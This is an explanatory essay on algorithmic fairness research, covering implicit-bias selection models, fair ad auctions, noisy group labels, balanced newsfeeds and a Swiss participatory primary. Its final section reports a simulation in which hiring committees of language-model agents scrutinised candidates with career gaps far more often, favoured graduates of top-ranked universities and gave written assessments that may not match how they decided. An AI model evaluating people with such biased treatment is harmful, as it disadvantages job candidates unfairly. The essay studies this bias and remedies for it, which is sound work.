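People can belong to more than one disadvantaged group. In *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, Mehrotra, Pradelski and Vishnoi (2022) multiplied the biases, so a person in two groups with β values of 0.9 and 0.8 has a combined β of 0.72. They found that separate minimums for each group can't recover all the lost value, but minimums for each combination of groups recover almost all of it.

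Suppose a firm picks 200 people from 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 black men and 100 black women. True values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in each group, but the selector is extremely biased against both women and black people. The best choice is the top 50 from each group, with a total value of 150. Now suppose the firm requires at least 100 women and at least 100 black people, in proportion to the pool. A black woman counts towards both minimums, so the selector takes almost all the black women, which leaves room for almost all the white men. It picks almost no white women or black men, and the total value is about 100. Without the rule it would have been about 125, so the proportional rule does harm in this case.

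Lower minimums of about 67 each bring the total to about 133, or eight-ninths of the best possible. Mehrotra and colleagues proved that no pair of separate minimums can achieve more than eight-ninths in this setting as the bias becomes extreme. Requiring 50 from each of the four combinations gives the full 150 whatever the bias. But the number of combinations doubles with each added attribute. The guarantee also holds only for large pools, so it may be of little use for a shortlist of ten.

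Their paper also lists assumptions it shares with related work. People's values are drawn independently, the bias is fixed from outside the model, and the model leaves out how people might respond to the rule.

### Where the bias comes from

Celis, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Evaluation Processes*, replaced the fixed multiplier with a two-parameter model of how an evaluation goes wrong. The first parameter is the cost of information. An admissions officer may know what a grade means at a familiar university but would need time to find out about an unfamiliar one. When information about a group is harder to get, the group's scores become noisier. The second is risk aversion, which makes overrating someone worse than underrating them and so tends to push scores down.

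The authors compared the model's output with real score gaps using the total variation distance, where 0 is a perfect match. For birth category, an official classification of social disadvantage, the distance in the 2009 exam data was 0.09, against 0.14 for a model based on a multiplier. For citations of men's and women's research papers, it was 0.03 against 0.08, and for gender in the exam data, it was 0.07 for both models. The authors assumed that the advantaged group's distribution was the true one for everybody, so a close fit shows that the model can reproduce a gap but doesn't show that bias caused it.

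The model lets a policymaker compare constraints with changes to the evaluation itself, such as structured interviews or an exam in the candidate's own language. In simulations based on the exam data, no single intervention was always best. These alternatives have mattered more in the United States since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on race in university admissions.

In *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection*, the selector's scores are accurate, and the disparity arises earlier, when candidates decide how much effort to make. One group expects less from winning a place, perhaps because its members see others like them earning lower salaries. In a simple version of the model, everyone starts with the same ability, the two groups are equal in size, and there are places for 20% of candidates. People in group A value a place at anything from 0 to 1, and people in group B at anything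 from 0 to 0.8. With a very large pool, competition pushes the effort needed to about 0.71, and only people who value a place more than that will make it. That is 29% of group A and 11% of group B.

A lower-bound constraint has no undervaluation to correct here, because the people chosen actually achieved more. The paper instead compares two other remedies, offering more places and narrowing the gap in what people expect from those places. Its case study estimates the perceived gap from the 2024 IIT entrance exam. The paper also weakens a premise of the 2020 theorems, because two groups with equal ability may no longer have equal achievements by the time they apply.

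Kumar and Vishnoi (2025), in *Matchings Under Biased and Correlated Evaluations*, studied two institutions with the same bias β, where every candidate prefers the first. They varied how similar the two institutions' criteria are. When β is 0.8 and there are places for about half of all candidates, the fairness ratio, which compares the share of each group that wins a place, is about 0.8 if the criteria are identical and about 0.64, or β squared, if they are unrelated. The ratio is higher with identical criteria because the first institution has already taken the group A candidates who would score highest at the second. If the criteria are unrelated, the second institution still has high-scoring group A candidates to choose from, and group B faces the full bias again.

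The effect is much larger when places are scarce. With places for 4% of candidates and β at 0.96, the formulas give a ratio of about 0.34 for identical criteria and 0.01 for unrelated ones. A small bias can therefore almost exclude a group, and aligning the criteria can reduce the disparity without making either evaluation less biased. Kumar and Vishnoi proved that closer alignment never lowers the ratio when fewer than half of the candidates can be admitted and the bias is mild enough for the first institution to admit some of group B. With stronger bias, closer alignment can lower the ratio.

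## Building fairness in compared with auditing afterwards

Every method described so far needs the cooperation of whoever runs the system. A researcher outside Facebook can't add a fairness constraint to its ad auction, but can buy an ad, record who sees it and publish the result without the company's code or consent. Such an audit measures the system as it runs, so it can detect bias from causes that nobody thought to model. But an audit doesn't correct the bias it finds, and a good result in March is weak evidence about June, when other advertisers may be bidding. A constraint controls the output every time the system runs, as long as the assumptions behind its guarantee hold.

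Adjusting finished decisions also differs from auditing, because it changes the outcome and so needs access to the decisions. Such adjustment is hardly possible with online ads, because the platform sells each slot in a fraction of a second and can't take back an ad a user has already seen.

This comparison is based on what the methods can do, not on a statement by Vishnoi. The group's work on advertising starts from audit findings.

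### What audits of job ads found

*Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2019) cites an experiment in which women saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs than men with similar profiles. It also cites a 2018 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of an ad for careers in science and technology, which the advertiser had designed to be gender-neutral. More men than women saw the ad on every major platform. On Facebook the difference was 20%, although 52% of its users were women.

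Competition between advertisers can produce such a gap without anyone intending it. In an example adapted from the paper, a website's visitors alternate between men and women. A clothing company bids $1 for each woman and nothing for men, an employer bids $1 for everybody, and a coin toss settles ties. The employer's ad reaches every man and, on average, half of the women, so about two-thirds of the people who see it are men.

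An audit would find the two-to-one ratio, but an outsider may not be able to tell whether competition, the platform's own predictions or the employer's targeting caused it. The employer could try to fix the ratio by running separate campaigns for men and women, but according to Celis and colleagues, platforms often reject these for fear of discrimination.

They also wrote in 2019 that platforms had no mechanism to check for this kind of discrimination, but that is no longer true everywhere. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Facebook's owner Meta began in January 2023 to adjust the delivery of housing ads so that the people who see an ad more closely match the eligible audience in sex and estimated race. Outside pressure can therefore sometimes get a platform to cooperate, which a fairness constraint requires.

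### An auction with limits on each audience

In the 2019 design, the platform sets a minimum and a maximum for each group's share of an advertiser's audience. For example, it might require that women make up at least 45% of the people who see a job ad, while leaving a clothing company free to target women. The design maximizes the platform's revenue within these limits.

The design builds on the economist Roger Myerson's 1981 auction, which earns the seller as much as it can expect to get. Myerson's auction converts each bid v into a "virtual value":

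v − (1 − F(v)) / f(v)

Here F(v) is the probability that the advertiser bids less than v, and f(v) is the probability density at v. The amount subtracted accounts for the profit the advertiser keeps. The slot goes to the advertiser with the highest virtual value, and the platform earns, on average, the winner's virtual value.

Celis and colleagues proved that the best auction under the limits is the same auction with each advertiser's virtual value adjusted by a fixed amount for each group. Suppose the clothing company's virtual value for one woman is 60 cents and the employer's is 50 cents. If the employer's adjustment for women is 15 cents, the employer wins and the platform expects to earn 10 cents less. The adjustment doesn't depend on the bid, so advertisers still do best by bidding what the slot is worth to them.

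Finding the right adjustments is the hard part, because revenue can rise and fall several times as they change. The algorithm therefore searches over coverage, which is how often each advertiser wins a user from each group. A platform that tosses a coin to choose between two auctions gets the average of their coverages and the average of their revenues. The best auction for that average coverage must earn at least the average revenue, so revenue is a concave function of coverage, and a step-by-step search can't get stuck at a peak below the maximum. At each step the algorithm calculates which adjustments produce the coverage it has reached.

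The theorem assumes that the platform knows the distribution of bids, that advertisers' bids are independent and that every advertiser sometimes wins users from every group. The authors expect the last assumption to hold in practice, though the clothing company in the example would violate it.

Vishnoi and his coauthors tested the auction on bids that advertisers placed on Yahoo's 1,000 most popular keywords in 2002 and 2003. The data don't record who saw the ads, so they used each pair of related keywords to stand in for two groups of users. Most of the 14,380 pairs were already fairly balanced, so they used only the 3,282 that were not. Even when each advertiser had to win both keywords equally often, revenue fell by less than 5%, and on net less than 5% of the slots moved from one advertiser to another.

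The small loss is encouraging, particularly as the test used the harder cases. But the test used keywords in place of people, relied on bids more than twenty years old, and ignored the fact that campaigns on real platforms start and stop at different times. An advertiser could also meet the limits with an ad designed to appeal only to men. The audience would then be balanced but the applications would not, and somebody would have to audit the running system to find out.

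### When the group labels are wrong

The auction takes each user's group as given, but a platform or a bank often has to guess it or rely on faulty records. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes*, by Celis, Huang, Keswani and Vishnoi, deals with this problem for classifiers.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 female and 1,000 male applicants, and its records list 30% of the women as men and 10% of the men as women. It approves 36% of the women and 50% of the men, so the true fairness ratio is 0.72. In its records, however, 302 of 800 women and 558 of 1,200 men were approved, or about 38% and 47%, which gives a ratio of 0.81. If the bank checked its records against a minimum ratio of 0.8, it would wrongly conclude that it had complied.

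If the bank knows the two error rates, it can recover the true numbers of women (W) and men (M) approved:

- 0.7W + 0.1M = 302
- 0.3W + 0.9M = 558

The solution is W = 360 and M = 500. The 2021 version of the paper writes the fairness constraint in terms of these recovered figures. The method requires each group's error rate to be below one half and the errors to fall at random within each group. That may not be true of a program that guesses race from surname and address. The bank could estimate the error rates from a small sample with verified labels, but the guarantee weakens in proportion to any mistake in the estimate.

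With enough data, the resulting classifier is very likely to fit the training data at least as well as the best classifier that meets the true constraint, and to have a true fairness ratio of at least τ − 3δ, where δ is a chosen tolerance. For a linear classifier with ten features, the error rates above, a tolerance of 0.05 and the paper's other settings for COMPAS, the formula gives this guarantee only with hundreds of billions of records. The COMPAS data cover 6,172 people. The theorem therefore shows that the approach is sound in principle, but the practical case for it depends on the tests.

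In those tests the authors added errors to the labels and required a ratio of 0.9 on statistical rates:

| Data and groups | Method | Accuracy | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | No constraint | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Adult, by sex | Constraint that ignores the errors | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Adult, by sex | Corrected constraint | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| COMPAS, by race | No constraint | 0.67 | 0.66 |
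| COMPAS, by race | Constraint that ignores the errors | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| COMPAS, by race | Corrected constraint | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The correction raised the ratio in both cases, but accuracy was poor. About 24% of the people in the Adult data have high incomes, so a program that labelled nobody a high earner would also be right 76% of the time. On COMPAS, a program that gave everyone the same answer would be right about 53% of the time. A looser target of 0.7 gave a better balance on COMPAS, with an accuracy of 0.66 and a ratio of 0.73. The ratios also come from test data with errors in the labels, so the table does not directly measure fairness between the true groups.

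### A balanced feed and its readers

A system can meet its constraint exactly and still not achieve what the constraint was meant to achieve. The group's newsfeed algorithm is the clearest example, because a large experiment has since tested something close to the social assumption behind it.

*An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (Celis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2018) builds limits into the way a feed learns. The algorithm shows an item, records whether the reader clicks, and updates the probability of showing each type of content. Without limits, nearly all the probability moves over time to the type that gets the most clicks. The paper's method sets a minimum and maximum probability for each type at every step. If neither Republican-leaning nor Democratic-leaning articles may exceed 75%, at least a quarter of what a Republican sees will be Democratic-leaning.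 The algorithm can still choose the articles within each type that suit the reader best.

The faster of their two algorithms usually shows the mix that would get the most clicks under the limits, given what it has learned so far. It occasionally explores by drawing from another permitted mix, but does so less and less often. Its total loss of clicks, compared with the best permitted feed, is guaranteed to grow only with the logarithm of the number of items shown, so the average loss per item shrinks towards zero.

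A feed that meets the constraints may earn less than an unrestricted one. In the 2018 tests, revenue fell by about 5% when the share of any type of content could differ between readers by at most 75 percentage points, and by about 8% when the limit was 60 points. The conference version, *Controlling Polarization in Personalization* (2019), added a test on conservative and liberal news articles and reported that the algorithm could control polarization.

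Polarization here means the mix of articles in the feed, whereas the public worries about what readers believe and how they feel about each other. *Balanced News Using Constrained Bandit-based Personalization* (2018) connected the two, arguing that constrained feeds can help combat "opinion bubbles".

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested that connection with 23,377 American users around the 2020 presidential election. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in a treatment group's feeds. These posts made up 36% of what that group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The researchers found no detectable effect on any of eight attitude measures, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard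 deviations or more.

The experiment did not test a required minimum of opposing content. Posts from the other side increased only modestly, and most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear leaning. Three months during an election may also be too short to undo years of habit. Still, the result is strong evidence against assuming that a more balanced feed will soon make readers less polarized. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, likewise concluded that the findings show the limits of changing feed algorithms to reduce polarization.

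In the Facebook data, the median user already got 14.7% of their content from sources on the other side, so the 10% minimum that EPFL gave as an example in 2018 would have changed nothing for that user. A minimum could still be worthwhile because some people have much more one-sided feeds, or because citizens ought to see opposing views whether or not doing so changes their minds.

### Who sets the numbers

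In most of the papers, the limits are an input. A Swiss political movement, Appel Citoyen, let voters decide on them in 2018, when it held a primary to choose 96 candidates for an assembly that would rewrite the constitution of the canton of Valais. Evequoz, Rochel and colleagues (2022), two of whom sat on the movement's board, describe how the primary worked in *Diverse Representation via Computational Participatory Elections*.

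The first vote was on three criteria: equal numbers of men and women, minimum numbers from each of three age bands, and reserved places for different parts of each district. All three passed, with 70% to 77% in favour. Three months later, 1,308 people voted on the 151 candidates. The count then selected the group of candidates with the most total votes among the groups that met the criteria.

This has the same form as the newsfeed example at the start, with votes in place of clicks. The organisers wrote it as an integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem with whole-number choices. Off-the-shelf software can solve a problem of this size exactly. Celis, but not Vishnoi, co-wrote the account, which cites their joint work on committee elections. FairElection, a later online tool for running such elections, uses a linear-programming algorithm developed at EPFL, according to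 GGBA's *The “made in Valais” election simulation platform FairElection awarded* (2022).

The criteria lowered the winners' vote total most in the district of Monthey, where 28 people stood for 17 places. The winners had 1,440 votes between them, 67 fewer than the 17 most popular candidates. One candidate lost with 64 votes while another won with 27, because the rules required four winners over 65 and only four people that age had stood. The criteria changed nothing in four of the eight districts. But across all districts, 31 of the 96 winners were certain of a place before anyone voted, because their category had only just enough candidates.

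The process gave the numbers more legitimacy than an engineer's choice would have had, but voters could only accept or reject criteria the board had drafted, and just 347 people took part in the first vote. A local commentator still complained that a robot had chosen the candidates.

The Swiss voters at least had an easily understood question, because the movement had published what each criterion would mean in seats. Choosing between fairness measures is harder. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources staff and 35 job seekers a dashboard, FairAware, that showed four fairness measures for a job-matching program. Forty-two of the 70 correctly named the group that the program disadvantaged most. But their median score on a test of how the measures worked was only 43% after they used the dashboard, up from 40% before. People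 already familiar with fairness measures felt more confident but didn't understand them much better, and the human resources staff did no better than the job seekers.

The participants had about 17 minutes with the tasks, so they might learn more with practice. Even so, the results favour asking the public about concrete outcomes, such as how many places each group would get, over asking them to choose between a false discovery rate and a false positive rate.

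### What the numbers leave out

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Selbst, boyd and colleagues made a broader objection, that computer scientists define the problem as the algorithm alone and leave out the people and institutions that determine whether the outcome is fair. For instance, a risk score can satisfy any fairness formula while judges follow it for some defendants and override it for others. Selbst and colleagues also argued that no formula can fully capture fairness, because it depends on procedure and context and remains open to dispute. They added that introducing a technical system changes how the people around it behave.

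Probably the best reply is that, without having to define fairness, a constraint can record a decision people have reached by other means, in a form that others can read, dispute and change. The Valais primary worked this way, and a published rule of "8 men and 9 women" is easier to challenge than a party committee's private judgement. Leaving the rule out would not solve the problem of missing social context, since an algorithm that maximises only clicks or revenue doesn't account for that context either.

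The reply answers the complaint about definitions better than the complaint about boundaries. The auction can't control whether an ad appeals to women, and the newsfeed algorithm can't control what readers conclude. In Valais the change in behaviour was partly welcome. One woman said she had stood for election because the rules gave women a real chance of winning. Nobody could have predicted that from the vote-counting program. Finding such effects, good or bad, requires studying the people involved.

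### Hiring by language-model agents

The constraint method assumes that there is a score to maximise and a rule that makes the selection. There may be no such rule when a company leaves hiring to a committee of language-model agents that read CVs, argue and vote. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated such committees with three models. They made versions of real CVs that differed only in details such as a career gap, the rank of a university or a cue to the candidate's identity, and collected more than 311,000 records of how the agents reached their decisions.

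Hire rates differed little between the versions, but the agents treated candidates differently during the evaluation. With one model, the agents raised gap-related concerns in their written assessments of 94% of candidates with a career gap and 32% of those without. Graduates of top-ranked universities got higher scores for otherwise identical CVs. An audit that compared only hire rates would have missed both differences.

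A lower-bound constraint on the final hires would also have missed these differences in scores. An employer could apply one to the committee's scores, but it has no effect where hire rates are already nearly equal. In the part of the study that tested remedies, the committees hired about 93% of candidates, which left little room for a gap in hire rates. If there were one place for every twenty applicants, the same differences in scores could determine who was hired.

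Zhao and colleagues instead gave the agents instructions aimed at the problems they had found, such as not treating a career gap as a risk without evidence relevant to the job. Their combined measure of unequal treatment fell by 72%, and the hire rate fell by about two percentage points. A general reminder to avoid bias made the combined measure slightly worse. The targeted instructions come with no guarantee, and the effect of cues such as university rank was hard to remove. The agents also gave their assessments on request, and these may not reflect how the models reached their decisions.

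A designer could put a numerical limit on the process itself. For example, the agents could propose which candidates need further investigation, and ordinary code outside the models could enforce a fairness ratio on those requests. Choosing the limit would still be difficult. In one comparison, the agents asked to investigate 30.5% of white British candidates and 35.7% of black British candidates with equivalent CVs. That is a ratio of 0.85, so a rule set at the usual 0.8 would have allowed this disparity.
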